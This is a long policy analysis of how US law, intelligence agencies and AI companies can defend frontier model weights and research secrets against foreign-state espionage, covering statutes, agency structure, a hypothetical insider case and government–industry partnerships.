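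Some of the authors could profit from their recommendations. Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security assessments, audits and red-teaming (having specialists attack a system to test it). Lahav and Nevo co-founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring AI agents.

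The authors declared these interests, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The high rank of red-teaming still deserves some caution. The exact order of the lists does too, because few people did the scoring. Irregular has less obvious reason to promote confidential computing, which RAND's earlier specialists also supported.

### Years of work and slower research

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach it within six months of deciding to. They began with buildings, chips and other requirements that take years to prepare.

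That may be too late for its main purpose, protecting a company that is close to automating AI research. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The most valuable models may therefore exist for a year or more before any company can protect them from a determined state.

Isolated networks show how uncertain the schedule is. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that they were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had given less attention to the physical security that these networks would also need.

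Protecting training methods at the highest levels could mean restricting remote work, travel and communication, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Researchers who dislike those rules could move to a rival and take what they know with them. If the rules slow the company's work, it could also lose the lead it is trying to protect.

More money would not solve every problem either. An attacker can plant harmful material in the outside data companies train on, and Thiergart and colleagues say even the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated opponent.

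### Where knowledge of the attacker still matters

None of these defences reliably reveals who is attacking or why. If a data limit blocks a large transfer, the company learns that someone or something attempted it. A careless engineer, a criminal and a Chinese intelligence officer could all trigger the same alarm. The company might dismiss an employee who was working for a foreign service without learning that the service had also recruited someone else.

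A defence against a leading state therefore combines shared measures with others that require knowledge of that state.

| Part of the defence | What works against any attacker | What requires knowledge of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Limited access and two-person approval | Recognising that an employee's new contact works for its intelligence service |
| Suppliers and investors | Inspecting chips and checking software | Identifying the firms it secretly controls or influences |
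| Software | Isolated networks and independent layers of security | Learning which undisclosed flaws it plans to use |
| Testing | Trying to steal the weights by every known route | Imitating its methods realistically |
| Distillation | Grouping accounts that act together | Tracing resellers to the developer behind them and any link to its government |
| Deterrence | Making theft expensive and likely to fail | Attributing an attack and choosing a response its leaders would fear |

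Some of this knowledge is useful against more than one country. RAND wants SL4 security teams to have experience with state attackers, and someone who has dealt with Russian hackers will recognise some Chinese techniques.

Even the choice of security level depends partly on who the likely attackers are. Anthropic's policy would match protection to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety agreement. If the United States and China made such an agreement and could verify it, companies in the two countries might no longer need to defend their weights against each other's governments. They would still need intelligence about other states to decide which of them could mount a serious attack.

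## Legal powers and the agencies that hold them

An AI company can restrict who copies its model weights, but only government agencies can tap a suspect's phone, search his home or arrest him. Some of the American laws they use apply to spies from any country, while others apply only to countries that officials have put on a list. China is on all the main lists, but Saudi Arabia, the home country of the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, is on very few.

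### Laws that apply to any country

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes. For ordinary trade-secret theft, under section 1832, prosecutors must prove that the thief meant someone other than the owner to profit, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. For espionage, under section 1831, they must instead prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a "foreign instrumentality", meaning an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. The judge in Linwei Ding's case found this link to a foreign state unproven. The benefit can be military or diplomatic as well as economic. An ordinary private foreign company does not count as a beneficiary, even if its government would welcome the theft.

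Both offences protect only information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, so a company with careless security may lose its legal protection if its files are stolen. Both also cover attempts and conspiracies, so the FBI can build a case without letting a real secret leave the country. A jury convicted Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer whom Belgian police arrested in 2018, only of attempt and conspiracy.

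Another law, section 951 of the federal criminal code, punishes anyone who acts in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. The maximum sentence is ten years, and prosecutors need not prove that the agent stole anything. The student whom Xu handled in Chicago had mostly bought background reports on eight people the ministry might want to recruit. Section 951 covers agents of every government but exempts people doing lawful business, unless they work for Cuba, which remains from a Cold War list, or for another country the president has named as a threat.

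In February 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under section 951 only for conduct similar to traditional espionage. She set the same limit for the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which mainly concerns lobbying and publicity. An engineer who copied files for an intelligence officer could still face charges, but a consultant paid by a foreign ministry to befriend AI researchers might not.

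The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) lets the government secretly eavesdrop on people and search their property with an order from a special court. The government has to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power, friendly or hostile, or an agent of one. If the target is an American citizen or permanent resident, the government must show that the person is knowingly gathering intelligence in secret for a foreign power, in a way that involves or may involve a crime. The standard for other foreigners is lower. A company is not a foreign power unless a foreign government directs and controls it, so the FBI can't use FISA against an engineer who steals for a private rival and needs an ordinary criminal warrant instead.

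That part of FISA has no expiry date, but Section 702, which let the agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies, had one. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the court approved the whole programme for up to a year at a time rather than approving each target. Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, along with the rest of FISA's Title VII, according to the Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

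Collection has continued because the court had approved another year of it in March, and the law lets the agencies use that approval until it expires. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports the Brennan Center's calculation that this will happen on 17 March 2027, and an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. Members of both parties want to revive the law before the new Congress takes office. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes resistance from Senator Ron Wyden and others, who want major changes first, including a warrant requirement. In mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill.

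If Section 702 ends permanently, agencies that want a foreigner's messages from an American provider will need evidence and a separate order for each target. They have the most evidence about the intelligence services they already study closely. Losing Section 702 would probably push them towards concentration, because watching a lesser-known service would become slower and more expensive.

Executive Order 12333 divides counterintelligence work among agencies without naming any country. It bars the CIA from eavesdropping inside the United States except for narrow purposes such as training. The 1981 order has no expiry date, but a president can change it without Congress. Some of its limits have mattered more since June, when the lapse of part of FISA ended the requirement for a court order to target an American abroad. The remaining requirement is the order's rule that the attorney general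 must first find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

The attorney general's 2008 guidelines for the FBI set out how much evidence each stage of an inquiry requires. The lowest stage, an assessment, requires an authorised purpose but no evidence against any particular person. Managers can therefore order many assessments of possible Chinese recruitment and none of Saudi recruitment without breaking a rule. The laws in this group leave the FBI free to concentrate its effort or spread it.

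### Rules that list countries

In 2021, the Commerce Department named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government in Venezuela as "foreign adversaries." The department can block technology deals with companies that these governments own, control or direct, and in 2024 it used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans.

Other rules use the phrase "country of concern", and its meaning varies. In the Justice Department's limits on sending Americans' personal data abroad, in force since April 2025, it means the same six countries. The Treasury's limits on American investment in foreign AI and chip companies listed only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, when they took effect in January 2025. Congress told the Treasury in December 2025 to add the other five. These rules generally apply to organisations and to people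 living in the listed countries, so they usually don't cover a Chinese engineer who lives in California.

Export controls use longer lists with several tiers. Until recently, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a measure to stop this, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works.

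Since 19 November 2026 a company has needed a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers customers with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or one of about twenty other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million points on the department's scale of processing performance. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already serving such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027.

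The test based on the parent company makes it harder to hide behind a subsidiary in Singapore. The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of centres that work as one, so a customer could still rent 700 H100s in each of five unconnected centres, for a total of 3,500. These would be poorly suited to training a single large model, which needs fast links between chips, but they could run thousands of copies of a smaller one.

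The rule also covers countries that are not adversaries. It added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of a stated risk that chips would be diverted, but excluded buyers with American headquarters. It restored requirements for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The rule covers many routes in order to concentrate on one adversary, since few of the other embargoed countries have companies that rent computing power on this scale.

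According to Morrison Foerster, the same November rule formally deleted the export-control category for the weights of certain advanced models. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider regulation. American export law now protects the chips that run frontier models more specifically than the models themselves.

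The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, did not write the rule. Its announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule that someone else wrote. The bureau must still find the staff to process the licences and catch violators, even though other officials set this priority.

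Country lists determine in advance where government and companies direct much of their counterintelligence work. Every large cloud provider now has a legal reason to investigate who owns its customers. Its compliance staff will get better at recognising Chinese ownership, but have no such reason to learn how a Gulf intelligence service hides an investment. Adding a country to a list usually means a new regulation and a diplomatic quarrel, so a friendly government could spy on an AI company for some time before it was added.

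### An engineer under suspicion

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco finds that one of its engineers, a foreign citizen on a work visa, has uploaded training code to a personal account. A colleague has also twice seen him at lunch with a man from his home country's consulate.

The company acts first. It can read the logs of its own systems, examine his work laptop, cut off his access and ask him for an explanation. Breaking into his personal account would be a crime, and California law forbids secretly recording a confidential conversation. The company can dismiss him and sue for the return of the code under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, whoever he was working for.

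The company generally has no duty to tell the FBI about the engineer unless it holds classified contracts. If it does tell the bureau, agents may ask it to keep him in his job, with less access, while they identify the man from the consulate. The company can refuse and dismiss the engineer at once, which protects the code but warns everyone else involved.

What the FBI may do depends on its evidence.

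| Step | What agents must have | What they may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An authorised purpose | Check public and government records, interview people, use informants, watch him in public |
| Preliminary investigation | Information or an allegation that points to a possible crime or security threat | Work undercover; demand some phone and bank records without a court order |
| Full investigation | Specific facts that reasonably indicate a crime or security threat | Use any lawful method, with a court order where the law requires one |
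| FISA order | Probable cause that he is an agent of a foreign power | Intercept his messages and search his home in secret |
| Arrest | Probable cause that he committed a crime | Charge him and hold him for a court hearing |

The upload records would justify a preliminary investigation and very likely a full one. They would not justify a FISA order, because they show only that the engineer took the code. His lunch with a consular official was lawful and may have been innocent, since consulates help their citizens with passports and taxes. To get an order, the FBI would have to show that the official works for an intelligence service, or find other evidence that the engineer acts for the official's government.

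The legal standard is the same for every country, but the FBI can meet it more easily against its principal adversary because it has studied that country more. If the consulate is Chinese, the FBI's China specialists may already have a file on the man. If it belongs to a country that nobody has studied closely, the same two lunches may prove nothing, and the FBI will have to rely on an ordinary criminal warrant for the stolen code.

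The CIA and the NSA can help from abroad. They might identify the man through a source in his country's capital or collect his superiors' messages under what remains of Section 702. They could not use Section 702 against the engineer, because it never allowed them to target anyone inside the United States.

Prosecutors would probably begin with ordinary trade-secret theft. To add an economic espionage charge, they would need evidence of whom he meant to benefit, such as a message from the official asking for the code. A Section 951 charge would require proof that he had agreed to take direction. Lying to agents about the lunches would be a separate crime with a maximum sentence of five years.

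At trial, the government may have to choose between convicting the engineer and protecting a source. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can let prosecutors give the defence a summary instead of a secret document. If the judge decides that a fair trial requires the document itself, the government may have to drop the charge. The government can revoke the engineer's visa on much weaker evidence and without a jury, but he then goes home with whatever he remembers. The State Department can expel the consular official, but his government can send a replacement.

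In some versions of this case, the government can do little. If the engineer only listened to an offer, he has committed no crime. If he resigned and flew to a country that will not extradite him, an indictment would mostly restrict his travel. If he carried a training method in his head to a new employer, prosecutors would have trouble proving which of his ideas were the old company's secrets. And if he is an American citizen, the government would have to meet a higher FISA standard and would have no visa to revoke.

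### The fight over who leads

No single official can order the FBI, the CIA and the NSA to put more people on one country or fewer on another. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center coordinates their work but does not command it. In 2025 the House Intelligence Committee tried to change this by including the SECURE Act in its intelligence bill for the next fiscal year.

The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) would have created a National Counterintelligence Center under the director of national intelligence, with a Senate-confirmed head. The head could have ordered any intelligence agency to carry out an operation, or forbidden it to start one without the head's agreement. Agencies would have had to hand over all their counterintelligence information on request and promptly report every new investigation and planned arrest.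 The head would also have drawn up a single budget for the national counterintelligence programme and assessed how well each agency spent its share. Only the attorney general's power to prosecute would have remained outside the head's authority.

In a letter to Congress that newspapers reported on in October 2025, the FBI argued that the bill would give decisions to people who did not run operations and did not know the details of the threats. This objection has force in a case like the engineer's, where someone has to decide within days whether to arrest him or keep watching. It has less force against a central budget, because deciding how much to spend on countering each country is a different job from running a case. The long search for Ana Montes also showed how badly agencies can cooperate when nobody is in charge of them all.

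Central control would not have settled how far to concentrate on China. The SECURE Act did not give the new centre a list of countries, although another part of the bill proposed a senior manager for intelligence on China. A single director could have moved money between Russia and China much faster than several agencies negotiating with each other. But the director could also have made a larger mistake than any one agency, because in the allocation models a wrong ranking does the most harm when it governs the whole budget.

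Senator Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed nearly the reverse in 2025, moving the existing coordinating centre into the FBI. Neither plan has replaced the centre, which survived the intelligence act Congress passed for fiscal 2026. The House Intelligence Committee still calls it by its old initials, NCSC, in the summary of its fiscal 2027 bill. In that summary, the committee promises only "iterative progress" on counterintelligence, including better training, a review of whether existing programmes work, and closer ties between the centre and state and local governments.

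The Senate's version, described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would limit the director of national intelligence further, denying him police, subpoena and law enforcement powers and any internal security functions. Much the same restriction has applied to the CIA since 1947. A counterintelligence centre under the director could still plan and coordinate, but it would need the FBI to make an arrest.

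The Senate committee would also create counterintelligence offices at the Treasury and the Commerce Department. Both departments decide cases involving foreign buyers and investors, so these offices could notice a suspicious deal from a country the FBI was not watching. Another section would require the intelligence director to assess the risks of exporting AI technology, whatever the buyer's country, at least 90 days before the Commerce Department granted a licence. Other sections cover only listed countries. One would ban sending sensitive items through shipping companies from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

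The intelligence bill has since become one of nine divisions of the annual defence bill, according to the 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The combined bill is not law until both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

### Investigators and prosecutors

The FBI's public budget lists counterterrorism and counterintelligence under one heading, so outsiders cannot tell how many people work against foreign spies. The House committee wants the bureau to account for its spending on each mission separately. Congress would then have a basic figure for debating whether to concentrate on one adversary, but it would also need a breakdown by country.

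Case counts are a rough substitute. In January 2022 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology, and was opening a new one about every 12 hours. Few of them can have involved frontier AI, since ChatGPT had not yet been released.

Transfers to immigration enforcement had taken roughly 3,000 agents from the FBI by October 2025, leaving fewer people for such cases. In the earlier worked example, a government with a smaller budget should cover fewer adversaries. Cuts like these can therefore lead the FBI to concentrate on China even if nobody has decided that Russia or Saudi Arabia matters less.

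There may also be fewer prosecutors. In March 2025 Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, proposed reducing staff in Justice Department offices that handle counterintelligence and export controls, according to the advocacy group Justice Connection's *Fact Sheet on Todd Blanche's Devastating Leadership at the Justice Department*. The group is strongly critical of Blanche, and the proposal does not show that the cuts took place.

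The reported closure of the Disruptive Technology Strike Force is a clearer loss of coverage. The first five cases it announced, in May 2023, included two networks accused of buying equipment for Russia, two engineers accused of taking source code to Chinese competitors, and a Chinese network accused of supplying Iran. A team working only on China might have missed the Russian buyers, and one working only on Iran might not have recognised the Chinese suppliers. The strike force put prosecutors, FBI agents and export-control officers on the same cases, which is hard to do when each office works alone.

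The targets of the Justice Department's new Super Intelligence Task Force include foreign states and the people they sponsor, international criminal groups, and individuals or companies that commit fraud and other offences (J News Network, *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). Senior department officials Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead the task force, which *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, runs the White House body (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, October 2026).

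So far the task force looks more like a general AI enforcement office than a replacement for the strike force. On 3 December the Justice Department published guidance, prepared in coordination with the task force, on how prosecutors should judge the internal controls of companies that develop or use AI. The department's announcement, *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026), discusses limits on AI agents, monitoring and independent testing, but does not mention espionage. Neither this announcement nor the reported launch statement gives the number of prosecutors involved.

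The task force's two roles could also conflict. A company that finds a spy among its engineers may have to show the government how he got in, and the explanation may reveal weak controls. If the same task force might investigate those controls, the company's lawyers could advise it to dismiss him quietly and not tell the FBI.

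## How government and AI companies share the work

An AI company decides how much to spend on protecting its models, but other people bear much of the loss if the protection fails. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights, the company still has the model and most of its customers. If the service is Chinese, the company may lose hardly any sales, because China already blocks American AI services. People could lose much more if the service uses the stolen model to attack their computers.

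Suppose, using invented figures, that theft would cause an expected yearly loss of 100 units, of which the company bears 30. Spending x units on security multiplies the loss by exp(−x/10). The company stops spending when one more unit would save it less than one unit of its own loss. It therefore spends 10 × ln(30/10), or about 11 units, which leaves a total expected loss of about 33. If the company counted everyone's losses, it would spend 10 × ln(100/10), or about 23 units, and the total expected loss would fall to 10. A company that bore 10 or less of the original 100 would spend nothing.

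The government could correct this by paying 70 per cent of the company's security costs, matching the share of the loss that falls on others. Each unit would then cost the company 0.3, and the company would buy 23 units.

ODNI's *Economic Espionage* gives two more familiar reasons for low spending on counterintelligence. The money could pay for growth instead, and shareholders want growth. Shareholder pressure may increase when AI companies go public, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

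Companies may also underestimate their own losses. *The name is Spy, Corporate Spy* (Klement, 2026) summarises research by Andrew Kao and Karthik Tadepalli on American companies that spies had successfully targeted. The companies lost an average of 40 per cent of their revenue within five years, yet barely changed whom they hired or worked with. The research covers many industries, and the thefts that came to light were probably among the more harmful. Even so, a company facing a loss that large has a strong reason of its own to spend more on security. If it doesn't, a credible warning that it is a target might achieve as much as a subsidy.

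### What each side knows

A company knows what normal work looks like on its own systems, so it can notice when an engineer opens files unrelated to his project or when 500 accounts are sending similar questions. It also knows which of its research results would save a rival the most time, something an FBI agent could hardly judge.

The government may know that an engineer's new friend is an intelligence officer, or that a woman with the same cover story approached someone at another company last month. It can intercept messages abroad, check travel records and ask allied services for information. Gekker and colleagues point out that hostile states coordinate their campaigns and share tools, while companies often defend themselves alone.

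Suppose the government's information made each unit of security spending in the example above twice as effective. The company would then spend 9 units instead of 11, but the total expected loss would fall from 33 to 17. Sharing information is worthwhile even if the company cuts its own security budget as a result. The company would still spend less than would be best for the country.

### Memorandum 11

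President Trump made such help official policy on 5 June 2026. In section 4(c) of National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, he gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The section assigns the work to the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA, acting through the NSA's centre for AI security. It does not mention the FBI, although the bureau leads counterintelligence inside the United States.

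Government help to AI companies may include threat intelligence, joint exercises, assistance with vetting, protection for data centres, and security research that companies cannot do alone. Agencies may also offer the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive. The section names no country and singles out only one attack, "malicious distillation". It does not set a minimum level of help for every partner or a penalty for companies that decline.

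The agencies have said little publicly about the results. On 8 December the NSA said it was "collaborating with the labs" against foreign spies, but the statement Lotz quoted did not name any companies or mention the memorandum. Military investigators also say they are helping companies, though some executives call the help one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether every frontier company has a partnership or what each partnership includes.

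Some agencies that have experience helping companies may also be missing. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the White House's newest AI security project.

### Classified threat briefings

The Washington Post reported on 8 December that the CIA had begun giving some top-secret intelligence and analysis to leading American AI companies. Its sources were one current and two former officials, one of whom said the agency had created a new unit for the work. TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, but that the Post could not confirm which companies took part or how detailed the material was. The CIA declined to comment.

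The briefings reportedly cover where China is advancing or struggling in AI, and which American technologies its intelligence agencies are targeting. The information about targets is ordinary counterintelligence, but the information about China's progress could also help a company compete. For example, if a Chinese laboratory had spent months on a training method and then abandoned it, an American company that knew this could avoid the same mistake.

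American presidents and CIA directors long opposed using spies to help individual businesses, partly because it would favour the chosen firms over their competitors. The CIA gave stolen Soviet weapons plans to defence contractors during the Cold War, but those contractors were designing weapons for the government. In 2014, President Obama prohibited collecting intelligence for commercial advantage. President Biden's 2022 order says that collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage "is not a legitimate objective".

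The CIA would not tell the Post how the briefings fit with Biden's order. One possible explanation is that both presidents were regulating signals intelligence, such as intercepted messages, so their rules may not cover reports from human sources. Another is that the order restricts the reasons for collecting information, and the CIA may have collected this information to protect national security before deciding to share it. Under either explanation, the briefings could still favour a few large companies over smaller competitors.

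David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, argued in October for ending the ban on economic espionage entirely, according to Raw Story's *CIA smashes decades-old taboo by sharing top-secret intel with private companies* (2026). A month earlier, the current deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency now spied on Chinese companies working on AI and chips, but he did not mention sharing the results with American firms.

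China's Foreign Ministry said it was "gravely concerned" by a report of CIA intelligence for American AI labs, and its spokesperson Mao Ning accused American agencies of treating competition as a security issue and stealing trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*). Global Times' *China expresses serious concern over CIA aid to US AI firms* (2026) adds that she criticised the pursuit of "technological monopoly". Beijing has little credibility on commercial spying, since American courts have convicted people who stole for its benefit. Her complaint has some merit when applied to intelligence that helps companies choose their research, but little when applied to warnings about Chinese spies.

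Briefings can also fail to protect a company. A security chief with a clearance may learn that a recruiter works for a foreign service, but be forbidden to tell the uncleared engineers whom the recruiter is approaching. Agencies can write a version that can be shared because it omits the source or method, but it may be too vague to act on. In the Nvidia case, officials gave Jensen Huang no warning.

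A company that receives secrets also becomes a more valuable target. A spy inside it could tell China what the CIA knows, and Chinese investigators could use that to look for the agency's source. The briefings officials described concern only China, so an AI company approached by a Saudi or Russian service would gain little from them, even though the memorandum does not prioritise any one adversary.

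### Incident reports

Companies' reports can cover attackers from any country. A company may send the government the addresses a hacker used, a description of how someone approached an employee, or the pattern that linked a group of fraudulent accounts. The government can compare these with reports from other companies and send back a warning or the name of a suspect.

An NSA official gave an example of this kind of cooperation in 2024 (The Washington Times, 2024). The agency knew that hackers were targeting a product made by a company that worked with its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. It obtained one of the devices for its experts to examine while it worked with four companies to reduce the danger. The NSA's centre for AI security is part of the same Collaboration Center.

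In June 2026, Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws. It would identify flaws, coordinate repairs and help distribute updates, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*. The administration had earlier proposed a separate centre for sharing information about AI-related cyber threats. Both would help defend against hackers, but neither is an obvious place to report a stranger's suspicious approach to an engineer.

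The main weakness is that a company can stay silent about a breach, as OpenAI did after one in 2023, because existing reporting duties leave large gaps. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, required large developers to report certain serious incidents to the state. But it counted theft of model weights only if the theft resulted in death or injury, so a foreign service could copy a model without the developer having to report it under that law.

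### Joint testing

Government and companies can jointly test what a model can do, such as finding software flaws, and whether an attacker could steal it.

Trump's June order on AI security concerns the first kind. It directs the NSA to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and lets companies submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before wider release, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). The government can then warn a company about dangerous abilities in its model. The tests also help officials judge how much harm the theft of a model could do, but they do not make models harder to steal.

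In the exercises in section 4(c), NSA specialists might imitate a foreign service's attack, then show the company how they got in. The specialists know methods that a commercial testing firm may never have seen. But they may know some services' methods much better than others', so a company that passes a test based on Chinese hacking could still be vulnerable to a Russian saboteur or a fake job applicant.

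Companies have reasons to hesitate before letting the NSA test their security. A full list of a laboratory's weaknesses would be extremely valuable to a spy, and each government tester is another person who could leak it. The NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so it might prefer to keep secret some of the flaws it finds in widely used software. A written agreement could settle who sees the results, how soon the company gets them, and when the NSA must delete its copies.

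### Vetting and advice to staff

A company can check a job applicant's employment, education and criminal record, but it generally cannot search intelligence files for the applicant's contacts. Under section 4(c), agencies could help with that search if the company supplied names and described the access each person would have.

A full security clearance is badly suited to many AI jobs. It can take months, and the US government normally grants clearances only to citizens, while frontier companies employ many foreign researchers. A narrower check could be quicker and cover only people who can copy model weights or change training code. But if an agency refused to approve an engineer without giving reasons, the company would have to reject that person over a suspicion neither could examine.

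Even a thorough check mostly finds what has already happened. A foreign service may approach the engineer two years later, so the company also needs employees to report unusual contacts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave their staff new security advice in 2026 as concern about such approaches grew. Google's security team was able to look into the woman at the New York gym because the engineer had reported her.

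Advice to employees about suspicious approaches requires no security clearance and can work against any intelligence service. The FBI could make it more precise by describing the cover stories it is seeing. "Report anyone who offers a paid consultation and then asks to move to a private messaging app" is easier to follow than a general instruction to be careful. Employees must also be able to report an embarrassing contact without expecting to lose their jobs, or they may hide it and become easier to blackmail.

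### Protecting data centres

For physical protection, a company would give the government its building plans, supplier lists and details of its power supply. The government could warn of sabotage plots, inspect imported equipment and plan emergency responses with local police. The government also has powers the company lacks. For example, American law generally prevents private guards from jamming or shooting down a drone, so the company needs an authorised agency to respond.

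The company that trained a model may not own the data center where it runs. It might rent servers from a cloud provider that leases the site from someone else and buys power from a local utility. A threat briefing for the AI company is of little use if the person who controls the generators never hears it. Section 4(c) also refers to "our Nation's data centers", which leaves out those that American companies use abroad, where another government controls the police and may have its own interest in the models.

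### Rivals, lawyers and foreign customers

A company's report to the government, through any channel, may later help a customer or shareholder argue that the company was careless. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015 to protect companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack. It let the law lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025, then revived it for only months at a time. The protection was also designed for information about computer attacks, so it is poorly suited to a report about an engineer's lunch with a suspicious diplomat.

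The same law exempted such exchanges between companies from antitrust rules. Companies still have good reason to be cautious, since agreeing to refuse the same customer or discussing research plans could limit competition. They can reduce this risk by sharing only evidence of an attack and making their own decisions about customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about threats and security flaws.

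Rivalry can discourage companies from sharing information even when sharing is lawful. If Anthropic told OpenAI about a breach, OpenAI's sales staff could use it to win over Anthropic's customers. A company might suspect an engineer who has just left for a competitor, but keep quiet because it has no proof and he could sue. A government office can solve the first problem by removing companies' names before passing on reports, but it cannot fully solve the second, because the warning is useless without the engineer's name.

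Foreign customers may worry about the partnership. A European ministry that uses an American model might reasonably ask whether the NSA can see its questions. The company could reassure customers by keeping their data out of the security information it shares with the government and letting an outside auditor check. The CIA briefings make customers harder to reassure, even if information passes only from the agency to the company.

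The memorandum also puts part of the relationship between government and AI companies at risk. Section 3(b) tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. One such policy is that no company should be able to disable a system the armed forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the clause applies to companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, and many people see it as a response to a legal battle with the Pentagon. That battle was with Anthropic, whose models would be among the most valuable for a foreign service to steal.

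Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for threat intelligence sharing. A dispute over military use therefore doesn't have to stop the government from warning a company about spies. Foreign attackers will keep targeting the company during the dispute, but it might be reluctant to base its security on help that an official could decline to renew.

### Voluntary partnership and binding duties

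The administration prefers cooperation. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry to counter China, according to *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026). Companies may speak more openly to an agency that cannot fine them, and they can change their defences faster than officials can rewrite a regulation.

A voluntary scheme leaves out companies that refuse to join, and thieves may target those companies as others improve their security. Security that slows research also puts any company that adopts it alone at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has acknowledged this problem by declining to promise the strongest protections unless its competitors promise them too.

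The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, introduced in the House in June 2025, would give companies better guidance without requiring them to follow it. The NSA's centre for AI security would write an "AI security playbook" identifying weak points at AI companies and data centres, the parts of a model and the research insights most useful to a thief, and ways to stop an attack. The NSA would also consider when protection might require heavy government involvement, including a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a secure government facility.

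John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, sponsored the bill, but it covers theft by any state or other attacker with large resources. It has not become law on its own, though its supporters have also pursued the idea through the annual intelligence bills.

Deeks and Eichensehr want Congress to put more pressure than that on both companies and the executive branch. Including the executive branch matters because a duty on Nvidia alone would not have made officials share what they knew about Alice Huang. The congressional investigation Deeks and Eichensehr propose could reveal whether companies had ignored warnings or never received them. But it would not by itself oblige anyone to act, and a public hearing could expose weaknesses to the same foreign services.

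Feith's graduated scheme starts with voluntary help and adds duties once a company accepts classified information or a sensitive contract. This would spare a ten-person company the costs of a defence contractor, and it gives companies something in return. But a large company could avoid the duties by refusing the classified information and the contract, even if its model was more valuable than any weapon design. The security agreement he proposes for frontier laboratories would prevent this only if signing were mandatory.

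Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration in October to require federal AI safety standards and independent testing, according to Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. Binding rules could require every frontier company to protect its weights and report any theft. These requirements would apply regardless of the attacker's country, so they would cover threats that the government's China briefings do not.

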